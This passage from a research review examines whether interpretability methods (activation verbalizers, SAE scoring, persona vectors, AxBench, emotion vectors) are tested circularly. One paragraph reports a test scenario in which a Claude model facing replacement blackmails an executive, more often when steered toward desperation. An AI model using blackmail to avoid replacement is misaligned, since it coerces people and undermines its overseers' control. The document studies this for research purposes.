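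The baseline shows that these questions can be answered without the activations. Li and colleagues suggest that the verbalizers, which didn't have the text, could in effect recover it from the activations and then answer from their own knowledge. To see whether this was possible, they trained another model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. It scored 0.82 on currencies, compared with 0.79 for LIT, and 0.42 on constellations, compared with 0.41. It did somewhat worse than LIT on the two questions about athletes. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to explain most of LIT's performance.

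To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained subject models on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted stereotypes about their name. LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the text baseline, though part of this gap may come from LIT's training to give short answers. When they shuffled the facts among the people and trained the subject model on the shuffled biographies, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3 per cent. Its answers fitted the original stereotypes better than they fitted the facts the subject model had learned.

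In a third version, the countries, foods and other answers were invented as well. Both methods scored zero on all six questions, although a separate check confirmed that the subject model had learned the facts.

Li and colleagues then taught the verbalizer about a larger set of invented people, with at most ten possible answers to each question. When the subject model had also learned about these people, average accuracy over the six questions was 0.24 for LIT and 0.35 for Patchscopes. When it had learned nothing about them, the averages were 0.27 and 0.37. Chance probably explains some of the correct answers, but a method that reported the subject model's knowledge should have been more accurate when the subject model had learned about the people.

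The verbalizers may have done poorly because the facts were hard for any method to find in the subject model's activations. A simple classifier trained directly on those activations averaged only about 0.25 on the same questions. Li and colleagues also used fairly small models and mostly factual questions. Their results show that the usual benchmark can't distinguish reading a model's activations from guessing well about its input, and that these two verbalizers often seem to be guessing. A method might still extract knowledge that only the subject model has, but showing this would require questions that the verbalizer can't answer by itself.

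### Unreliable scores and circular scores

A score can also be misleading because it depends on which snippets the software happens to draw. If a feature scores 0.9 with one set of snippets and 0.6 with another, the score is unreliable, whether or not the test is circular.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four parts of the pipeline while scoring features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B: the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. They also compared three types of SAE. For all four scores they studied, the pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did. For the simulation score on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent. The largest share for the type of SAE was 11 per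 cent, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50 per cent.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes from one setting to another. If it is three times the variance between features, the ICC is 1/4. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is good. Estimates of the ICC can be slightly negative when the true value is near zero.

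| Score | New random draw, Pythia | New random draw, Apertus | Reworded description, Pythia | Reworded description, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Drawing new examples changed the ranking of features almost completely on most of these scores. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another little or no more than expected by chance. This instability isn't visible in average scores. On Pythia, the scores of individual features were unstable, but average detection ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora.

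Low reliability across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, another large collection of general web text, where a real difference in behavior is a less likely explanation. The study used only one judge and one layer per model, so the exact shares of variance may not apply elsewhere. It still gives good reason to distrust a small difference between two papers' SAEs if the papers used different pipelines.

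Van der Ben and colleagues say explicitly that they studied reliability and not validity, which is whether a score measures what it should. Chen points out that their method could not detect a cue that is present in every setting, because such a cue adds no variance. A simple model makes the difference clear. Write the score of feature i in setting j as

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ + cᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where qᵢ is the credit that the description deserves, cᵢ is credit that it gets for the wrong reason, and eᵢⱼ is noise that changes with the setting. Unreliability comes from e and circularity from c. If c is the same for every feature, it raises all the scores and leaves every variance unchanged.

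If c differs between features but stays the same across settings, it can make the scores look more reliable. For example, if q has a variance of 1 and e has a variance of 3, the ICC is 0.25. Adding undeserved credit that is unrelated to q and has a variance of 2 raises the variance between features to 3 and the ICC to 3/6, or 0.5. Two-thirds of the variance between features then comes from undeserved credit.

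Averaging over more random draws reduces the noise they introduce but does not change c, which needs a different remedy. For detection on Pythia, a single draw has an ICC of 0.18, and the standard formula for the reliability of an average implies that averaging about 14 draws would raise it to 0.75.

For the same reason, the high ICCs for reworded descriptions are less reassuring than they look. If someone changes "grief" to "sorrow after a loss", a judge will probably accept the same snippets about widows and funerals. The score will hardly change, and it will be just as high if the feature responds only to funeral words.

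## Are steering vectors tested against their own description?

Researchers derive most steering vectors from a description, such as "grief". A language model writes text to match the description, and researchers calculate the vector from that text. They then steer the subject model with the vector and ask a judge whether its writing fits the same description. If both the judge and the model that wrote the text treat grief as being about funerals, the vector will make the subject model write about funerals, and the judge will report that steering towards grief has worked.

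Persona vectors and AxBench, two influential ways of building and testing steering vectors, both risk this circularity, but each also includes steps that the description doesn't control.

### From a trait to a persona vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced an automated procedure for building persona vectors. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it in *PERSONA* to build vectors for ten traits, the two ends of each of the Big Five personality dimensions.

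They start with a short definition of a trait. From the definition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before a user's question. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. Claude also writes 40 questions that should bring the trait out, and a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100. The subject model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The vector is the difference between its average activations on the two groups of answers:

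v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

The researchers steer with αv, where α is the strength.

This calculation keeps every average difference between the two groups, whether or not it has to do with the trait. As a rough approximation, treat the activations as a sum of directions uₖ for separate properties, and let mₖ⁺ and mₖ⁻ be the average strength of property k in each group. Then

v = Σₖ (mₖ⁺ − mₖ⁻) uₖ

A property drops out of the vector only if its average is the same in both groups. If the prompts that encourage nervousness also lead to longer and more apologetic answers, the vector will also represent answer length and apology.

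The trait "consistent" shows how closely the parts of the pipeline can match. In everyday English, a consistent person behaves the same way from day to day, but Feng and colleagues define the trait as preferring routine and tradition and valuing "established methods". The encouraging prompt has the subject model prioritise "traditional and established methods", and the rubric gives credit for "sticking to established methods". A vector could get full marks on this rubric while making the model less consistent in the everyday sense, and no step in the pipeline would reveal it.

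Several studies also use a judge to choose the answers that go into the vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) keeps an answer only if it scores high enough for both the trait and coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026) sets both thresholds at 50 out of 100. *Neural Transparency* (2025) keeps answers to encouraging prompts that score above 50 and answers to suppressing prompts that score below 50. Filtering is sensible because a model sometimes ignores its prompt, and those answers would add noise to the vector. But the judge then applies its idea of the trait twice, first to choose the answers whose activations go into the vector and later to score whether the vector worked.

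*The Assistant Axis* (2026) started with a list of 240 traits and kept those with enough prompt pairs whose scores differed by at least 50 points. If the prompt writer and the judge understood a trait differently, this filter would probably remove it before anyone tested a vector for it.

### What the held-out questions add

Feng and colleagues tested their vectors on the 20 questions they had not used to build them. The vector replaces the system prompt, so the subject model has no written instruction to be careless, and any change in its answers must come from the change in its activations.

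For "careless", the average score rose from 2.8 without steering to 83.8 at a strength of 1. For "self-interested", it rose only from 7.7 to 12.6, and doubling the strength brought it to 20.8. The prompts, questions and rubric for "self-interested" also came from a single definition, so a shared definition doesn't guarantee that steering will raise the score much.

The failure is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues attribute it to safety training, which would make the model resist becoming selfish. They also tested their method on PersonalityBench, an existing benchmark with about 90 situational questions per Big Five dimension. There the method scored 4.75 out of 5 for the same end of agreeableness, labeled "antagonistic". They present this as evidence that steering can overcome safety training. The two tests used different subject models, questions, rubrics and judges, any of which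 could explain why the results differ.

Feng and colleagues also used the held-out questions to choose the layer at which to add the vectors, taking the best of five. This could inflate the reported scores a little, but it is unlikely to explain most of the effect, since the average score was 71.4 at the chosen layer and at most 56.9 at the others.

A more serious limitation is that quite different vectors can pass the same test. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built vectors for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" from OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. They could build working vectors after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and these early vectors also steered the finished chat model. Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those built for the same traits at the end of pretraining, which shows some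 resemblance but leaves room for large differences. They also found that several ways of prompting for a persona produced effective vectors, each of which brought out different facets of it. A vector that passes as "evil" is therefore one of many that would pass, and the test can't identify which of them, if any, the model itself uses.

### When another model writes the prompts

If a vector's success depended on one writer's idea of a trait, replacing the writer should lower its score. Feng and colleagues tested this by changing who wrote the system prompts. They kept Llama 3 8B as the subject model and measured each set of vectors on PersonalityBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. The score adds the results for the two ends of each dimension, so the maximum is 10.

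| Model that wrote the system prompts | PersonalityBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5, 1 billion parameters | 8.93 |

The vectors still worked with prompts from a very small model, which is good evidence that they don't depend on a quirk of Claude's writing. The comparison with other methods is less secure. Two alternatives, one that changes selected neurons and one that uses model-written trait descriptions as prompts, both scored 9.43. Persona vectors did better than both with Claude's prompts, but would have done worse with any of the Qwen prompts.

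All four writers worked from the same trait definitions, so the experiment doesn't test the definitions themselves. It also can't rule out associations that all language models share. The vectors for "calm" and "dependable" had a cosine similarity of 0.75, although the traits belong to different dimensions, and those for "outgoing" and "careless" had a similarity of 0.64. Steering towards "nervous" at a strength of 2 raised the "careless" score from 2.8 to 18.2. Feng and colleagues think the subject model learned these links from stereotypes in its training text. But the prompt writer learned from similar text and may have written some carelessness into its prompts for a nervous character. Checking whether the similarities change with the prompt writer would help separate these explanations.

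### How AxBench turns a label into a test

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing ways to detect a concept in a model's activations and to steer the model towards it. Its concepts are Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features in Gemma 2 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote most of these descriptions.

For each of 500 concepts per layer, GPT-4o mini writes 72 responses to ordinary instructions and works the concept into each one. Its prompt includes an instruction to avoid copying words from the description if possible. The Gemma model itself writes another 72 responses, with no mention of the concept, as negative examples. Researchers can calculate a vector from these 144 examples by subtracting averages, as with persona vectors, or train one another way.

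The test set has about 72 further examples for each concept, made in a similar way, plus some hard negatives. To create the hard negatives, GPT-4o mini lists words related to the concept, finds one with a second, unrelated meaning, and writes a response that uses it in that sense. For "grief", it might choose "wake" and write about the wake of a ship. A detector that responded to the word in any sense would fail on this example, but one that detected funerals rather than grief would still pass, because a ship's wake has nothing to do with funerals.

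| Step | Persona vectors in *PERSONA* | AxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the description | A definition based on the Big Five | An SAE feature's label, usually model-written |
| Text that builds the vector | The subject model's answers to prompts written from the description | GPT-4o mini's responses written from the description, and the subject model's ordinary responses |
| Questions for the steered model | Written from the description, but not used to build the vector | Instructions from AlpacaEval, an existing collection, chosen without the description |
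| Text that the steered model writes | Its own, without the description | Its own, without the description |
| What the judge receives | A rubric written from the description | The description |

The two groups in AxBench's training data differ in writer as well as in concept. By the formula for v, a vector built from them will contain some of the difference between GPT-4o mini's style and Gemma's. The hard negatives offer some protection because GPT-4o mini wrote those too, so a detector of its style would wrongly accept them. The later benchmark in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by having DeepSeek-V3.2 write both responses to each instruction, one with the concept and one without.

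### Detecting the concept without the network

Wu and colleagues included two detectors that don't use the subject model's activations. One is a simple classifier that uses a text's word counts and is trained on the same examples as the vectors. The other is GPT-4o mini, which reads the concept's description and rates how strongly the text expresses it. The table gives detection scores as average AUC, where guessing scores 0.5, and steering scores on a scale from 0 to 2.

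| Method | Uses the subject model's activations to detect | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier on activations | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting (GPT-4o mini for detection) | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature that best fits the training examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
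| Word counts | No | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature that the label came from | Yes | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Counting words gives a detection score within 0.03 of the best method's. Wu and colleagues say word counting exploits statistical biases in model-written text. With a baseline this high, a detection score of 0.94 is weak evidence that a vector tracks the concept.

The SAE results concern the labels more directly. Features averaged only 0.695 on text written from the labels Neuronpedia had given them. When the researchers instead used the training examples to pick features from the same SAE, the average rose to 0.917. So for many concepts, the SAE had a feature that fitted the label much better than the feature Neuronpedia had given that label, at least on GPT-4o mini's text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect the quality of the labels. A wrong label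 therefore lowers a score in AxBench, but the benchmark reports the low score as the SAE's, so a reader could easily conclude that the SAE had failed to find the concept.

The better-fitting features were no better for steering, scoring 0.157 against 0.165. Some of them may have responded to the writer's style rather than the concept. Others may detect the concept but have little influence on the output. The linear classifier's results show a similar gap between detecting a concept and influencing the output.

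### A judge with the label in front of it

To measure steering, Wu and colleagues have the steered model respond to ten AlpacaEval instructions per concept. GPT-4o mini gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept's name and ignoring the instruction. A response that scores 1 for the concept and 2 for the others gets 1.5 overall. The researchers choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and report results on the other half.

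Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894. In this method, a language model turns the description into an instruction, which the subject model receives with the user's question. The score is a useful reference point because it shows how well a model can do by following the description, with no change to its activations. Prompting also has an advantage on this test, because the template calls for content related to the concept even where it "seems out of context", and the judge then checks for that content.

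In one published example, Wu and colleagues amplified an SAE feature labelled "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and asked Gemma 2 9B to explain natural selection. The model wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success!" and went on to praise the participants' energy and the attendees' engagement. This output contains positive sentiment, but someone who had not seen the label might say that the feature makes the model write reports about successful events. The judge doesn't compare these two descriptions because it receives only the label. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, the judge at least has to pick the right set of texts out of three.

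### People and judges with the same rubric

Researchers often respond to worries about circularity by comparing the judge's ratings with people's. Feng and colleagues made a fairly thorough comparison. For each of the ten traits, they collected answers to five questions adapted from a standard personality questionnaire, at four steering strengths from −1 to 2. Three experts with doctorates in AI and sociology rated the 200 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing the steering strengths. GPT-4.1 mini (the study's usual judge) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same answers with the same rubric.

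The average correlation with the experts was 0.91 for each judge. The average scores were also almost identical, 3.28 for both models and 3.29 for the people. Some of this agreement was easy to reach because the answers ranged from strongly suppressed to strongly exaggerated versions of each trait, and nearly any attentive reader would put those in the right order. Still, the result makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1 mini was detecting traits that people could not.

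The experts' agreement with the judge doesn't show that the rubric was right, and the study's own scores give a reason for doubt. On the held-out questions, GPT-4.1 mini gave "careless" an average of 45.9 out of 100 over the four strengths and "self-interested" 11.5, or about 2.8 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. On the questionnaire items, with the other rubric, the same judge reversed the order, giving "careless" 2.15 and "self-interested" 2.35. The experts gave similar scores of 2.22 and 2.38. Five questions per trait is a small sample, and the two scales may not convert so neatly. But the experts and the judge can evidently agree closely on each answer while the choice of questions and rubric changes which trait seems easier to steer. Feng and colleagues treat the low questionnaire score for "careless" as support for their main results, in which that trait had responded to steering more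 than any other.

Replacing the judge also leaves the rubric untested. On the held-out questions, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave "inventive" scores of 96.1, 95.5 and 96.8 at the highest steering strength, but all three used the same rubric. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report high agreement between their judge and a human, and similar results with a second judge. These checks guard against a careless or eccentric judge. To test the rubric, researchers would need people to write their own rubrics from the name of the trait, or to read steered answers and describe what they have in common before being told the trait.

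### Outcomes without a judge

Some effects of steering can be measured with an answer key. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and measured side effects partly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Any method that changes activations and expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. These two tests measure how much steering damages the model's other abilities, but not whether it moved the model towards the right concept. To judge that, the study still relies on GPT-4o mini, which is given the concept's description.

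Their tests in other languages do provide evidence about the concept itself. On Gemma 2 2B, they compared English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. Steering with the difference of averages raised the concept score by 0.314 in English and by an average of 0.309 in the other four languages. A vector that only made particular English words more likely should have lost much of its effect in those languages. It might still have kept some if the steered model inserted English words or answered in English, and relevance to the instruction did fall more in those languages than in English.

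A test scored without a judge can still be confounded. Suppose a researcher builds a vector for careful reasoning from multiple-choice answers, and the careful answers choose option A more often than the careless ones. The vector will then also push the model toward A. If A is the correct option more often than the others in the test, accuracy against the answer key will rise, and the rise will look like better reasoning. Shuffling the options would expose the mistake.

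Behaviour in a game is less closely tied to the description than a judge's rating is. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) steered models towards anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness and had them play two games about dividing money. Their method trains small changes to a model's attention weights on examples from AxBench's larger datasets, instead of adding a fixed vector. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much to give another. In the Ultimatum Game, one player makes an offer and the other can refuse it. For each emotion and each of these three roles, the researchers checked whether the model's generosity or willingness to accept changed in the same direction as people's had in earlier experiments. A match earned two points and an ambiguous change one, for a maximum of 30.

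Across six models, the method scored between 15 and 22, with an average of 17.8. The comparison method, from earlier work on emotions in these games, averaged 15.2. Tossing a coin for each of the 15 conditions would average 15. On AxBench, the same method beat prompting on all six models, with overall scores between 1.51 and 1.62 out of 2. The two tests measure different things, and a model could represent anger quite well without bargaining like an angry person. But steering can evidently satisfy a judge looking for a named concept without producing the behaviour people would expect from the name.

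## What did model-written stories show about emotion vectors?

Sofroniew and colleagues started from words such as "desperate", as researchers do with persona vectors. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also the subject model, write stories based on each word, and they derived the word's vector from those stories. They then checked the vectors in several ways, some of which used no text written from the emotion word. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the work with a different writer, a different subject model or no network at all, and their results show fairly well which findings depend on the stories.

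### From an emotion word to a vector

For each of 171 emotion words, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories. The topics include a neighbour who wants to install a fence and a tenant who receives an eviction notice. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or "any direct synonyms", and to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. They read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the stories conveyed the intended emotion.

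They ran the stories back through Claude and recorded its activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all emotions, h̄, from the average for one emotion, h̄ₑ.

The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers generated deliberately emotionless dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and found the directions in which Claude's activations varied most across them. They removed enough of these directions from every vector to account for half of that variation:

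vₑ = (I − UUᵀ)(h̄ₑ − h̄)

The columns of U are the removed directions, and I leaves a vector unchanged. The main findings also held without this step.

Using the same topics for every emotion is a strength. The fence and the eviction notice appear under all 171 words, so whatever they add to the activations mostly cancels when the overall average is subtracted. Claude's habits in portraying a particular emotion remain after that subtraction. A jaw goes slack or a mouth opens in four of the five sample stories published for "surprised". Somebody wipes their hands on their jeans in two of the five for "nervous" and one of the five for "desperate". The neutral dialogues are about code, facts and practical tasks, so removing their main directions is unlikely to remove the effect of these physical details.

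Sofroniew and colleagues say that the vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds". They found that the vectors were most active on the parts of each story where a character's emotion is expressed or can be inferred, which is evidence that the vectors don't just represent Claude's general prose style. But because the stories couldn't name the emotion, those parts often describe characters' jaws and hands, so the vectors may still partly represent these stock descriptions rather than the emotion.

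The stories show what Claude associates with the word "surprised", so it makes sense to have Claude write them when the claim is about Claude's own concept of surprise, but a claim about surprise wherever it occurs needs text that Claude didn't write.

### Checks on other text

The first check used text that nobody had written from the list of emotion words. The researchers measured the vectors' activity on documents from four existing collections and found that the passages with the strongest activations illustrated the right emotions. Two of the collections consist of conversations with AI assistants, so models wrote some of the text, but the check is still independent of the stories. It is also rather informal, because a handful of the strongest passages can't show how often a vector misses an emotion or responds to something else.

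The second check used twelve messages to an AI assistant that suggest an emotion without naming it. In the message for "sad", the user's dog has died after fourteen years. In the message for "desperate", the user has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings and has just received an eviction notice. The messages generally activated the vector for the intended emotion. They are new, but their situations and vocabulary are much the same as any writer would choose for these emotions. A vector that responded to words about debt and job loss would also pass the test for "desperate".

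The third check changes only a number, such as a dose of Tylenol, so it is harder to pass by recognising vocabulary. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active. The two versions showed no clear difference in early layers, but the gap grew in later layers, where the network could have combined the number with the words around it.

Two other experiments kept most of the words fixed. In one, a user described a marriage as going either "really good" or "really hard", then mentioned an anniversary party in exactly the same words. In late layers, the "happy" vector's activity on those identical words differed between the two versions. In the other, a user was either feeling or "not feeling" an emotion. Early layers responded to the emotion word in both cases, but in the negated version the activity fell to nearly zero by the late layers. A detector of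 isolated words would not produce these results. But the experiments cover only a few situations, and a vector for "danger" would pass the Tylenol test as easily as one for "terrified".

### A probe that failed on natural text

Sofroniew and colleagues also report a failure that shows why the check on existing documents was worth doing. They wanted a probe (a classifier that reads activations) for an emotion that a character has throughout a conversation, whether or not the character shows it. A language model wrote five kinds of dialogue, including some in which a character hides an emotion and some in which the characters discuss something else. The researchers then trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had.

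On dialogues held out from training, the probe was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing. On natural documents, however, its activations were very low, and the passages with the highest activations had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned "idiosyncratic patterns in the training data".

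The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts and had the same quirks, so testing on them couldn't reveal the problem. This probe failed a check on natural documents that the main emotion vectors passed, and its failure makes their pass more informative.

### What steering adds

In the fourth check, the researchers gave Claude pairs of activities from a set of 64, such as formatting data or helping to defraud elderly people, and asked it to choose between them. They used the choices to score each activity with Elo, the rating system used in chess. They then added an emotion vector to Claude's activations while it read half of the activities, and compared the new scores with the old. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with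 how well that vector's ordinary activity had predicted Claude's preferences.

The result came from the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", so it avoids the circularity of asking a judge whether steered text sounds blissful. But it is weak evidence for the individual labels. If the 35 vectors differed only in pleasantness, the pleasant ones would raise preferences and the unpleasant ones would lower them, and the correlation could be just as high.

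Other steering results are difficult to explain by pleasantness alone. In one scenario, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovers that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 (5 per cent of the typical size of the activations) raised this rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting the vector reduced it to zero. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail less common, so the rate didn't simply increase with unpleasantness.

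The stories leave some doubt about what the "desperate" vector represents. In one published sample, a man keeps pursuing a woman after a lawyer warns him he will be arrested. In another, a scientist who has lost his project emails copies of his work to his personal address. A vector built from such stories might represent desperation, or more narrowly a willingness to break rules under pressure. Either would encourage blackmail. A vector built from stories about people who break rules calmly would be a useful comparison.

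### Two subject models and two writers

Sofroniew and colleagues also studied how the 171 vectors are arranged. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the next most, and so on. Each emotion's position along the first component correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of its pleasantness (valence), and its position along the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of its intensity (arousal). This resembles the arrangement psychologists have found in human ratings of emotions. The researchers treat it as a sanity check and say that simple word embeddings might well produce something similar.

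If Claude's stories caused the arrangement, stories by a different writer might produce a different one. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues tested this in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) with two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, using a prompt similar to the original, and then read both sets of stories. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer.

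| Subject model | Writer of the stories | Valence (first component) | Arousal (second component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Changing which model writes the stories changes the valence correlation by only 0.04 for either subject model. For arousal, the writer matters more than the subject model. Replacing Apertus's stories with Gemma's raises the correlation from 0.17 to 0.45 in one subject model and from 0.21 to 0.41 in the other. Apertus's correlation is much higher with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the difference isn't explained by each model doing best on its own stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of it, but they did not analyse the text to check.

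The original arousal result could therefore depend partly on how Claude writes. But the table covers only the second component, and arousal can also appear on the third, so Apertus's stories may contain information about arousal that the table misses. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) found that at one layer of another Gemma model, the second component had a correlation of 0.41 with arousal, while the second and third together reached 0.71.

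The valence result is more secure but still limited. Both writers were language models following similar instructions, and van der Ben and colleagues say that text written without any model would be a stronger control. The valence correlation is also weak evidence that a particular vector has the right label, because swapping the vectors for "guilty" and "lonely", two unpleasant emotions, would hardly change it. The study included no steering, so it doesn't show that either model uses these vectors.

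### Word vectors with no network

The ban on naming the emotion was meant to ensure that the emotion vectors represented emotions rather than emotion words. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much the ban achieves by replacing the language model with *static word vectors*. Each is a list of 300 numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near. A word has only one vector, so "sharp" is represented identically in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each story by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order.

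Stories that avoid the word "desperate" can still contain words that often occur near it, such as words about arrest, unemployment or a broken marriage. If those words are enough to identify the emotion, identifying it from a language model's activations doesn't show that the model has combined them into anything more.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so Barenholtz used an independent set that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written from the same prompt. The set covered 12 emotions and 100 topics. The stories often broke the ban, and 709 were left after the set's creator discarded those that did. Barenholtz built a direction for each emotion using nearly the same method as the original, and tested the directions on 188 stories about topics not used to build them. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

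| Static word vectors | Stories, direction built from stories | Stories, direction built from the emotion word alone | Human-written comments | Human-written comments without emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.838 | 0.752 | 0.791 | 0.783 |
| Word2Vec | 0.873 | 0.779 | 0.804 | 0.794 |
| fastText | 0.876 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.811 |

The directions built from stories gave the correct answer among the 12 emotions 41 to 51 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 11 per cent. Directions built from the emotion word alone still reached 28 to 33 per cent.

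A language model may write unusually obvious stories, so the last two columns use GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human raters labelled with 27 emotions. Barenholtz built new directions from these comments, then discarded every comment containing an emotion label, a synonym or a related form, about a quarter of the total. The AUC fell by only about 0.01. The words around an emotion therefore identify it fairly well even in text by people who weren't told to avoid naming it. Because the directions were new, the result doesn't show whether a direction built from a model's stories would work on people's comments.

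Barenholtz's results do not show that Claude's vectors contain only word associations, because he had neither Claude's stories nor its activations and so could not compare the two methods directly. In a related test, he compared static word vectors with published results from 25 language models on separating sentences about pain from other sentences. The static vectors had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, and the language models had 0.91 to 1.00. Static vectors were also poor at telling pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas the directions in all 25 models separated the two.

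The pain comparison also shows that a list of keywords is too weak a baseline. An earlier review found that keywords scored at most 0.73 on the same sentences and concluded that the language models' success did not come from vocabulary. But static vectors scored about halfway between the keywords and the language models.

Barenholtz points out that static vectors can't test the prompts in which only a number changes, or the effects of steering. He considers these the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself. The anniversary party and negation experiments seem to belong in the same group, because they also depend on how the network combines words. The static vectors mainly weaken the evidence from the twelve messages and from the ban in the story prompt.

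### Claude's stories in another model

In September 2026, Hollowell repeated the study of how the vectors are arranged, this time using Gemma 2 27B as the subject model. Gemma 2 27B was a base model, meaning one not trained to act as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again the writer, and it wrote 205,200 new stories from the original prompt. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion.

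In Gemma, the correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, compared with 0.81 and 0.66 in Claude. Gemma had not written the stories, so its vectors can't merely reflect a model's response to its own prose. But every vector still came from Claude's stories, and Hollowell limits the findings to "emotion as Claude renders it in fiction".

Despite the close match, Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated. It appeared only in later layers and with the full list of emotions. When he used random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43.

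Hollowell also repeated the analysis with Gemma's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. These gave a correlation of 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal, which makes it harder to use the arrangement as evidence of emotion concepts. The valence result holds when the writer of the stories changes, but much of it is already present in the embeddings. The layers seem to add arousal, but that result depends on the stories and on the choice of emotions.

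Hollowell's version of the twelve-message test failed, because the vector for the intended emotion was never the most active of the 171. After he corrected for some vectors being more active than others on every message, its vector ranked in the top 15 for all twelve. He doesn't count this as a success, because he chose the correction after seeing the failure. He had also measured the activations at the end of the user's message, where the original study had found a weaker link with the emotion of the reply than at the start of the assistant's turn.

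### What Gemma's vectors do on natural text

Hollowell then ran the vectors over 47,274 documents from the same four sources as the original check. The most active passages were generally emotional and appropriate, but for 53 per cent of the emotions, the strongest activation fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten vectors related to joy peaked on the same digit, part of a placeholder for somebody's name. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so the emotion vectors did better than chance.

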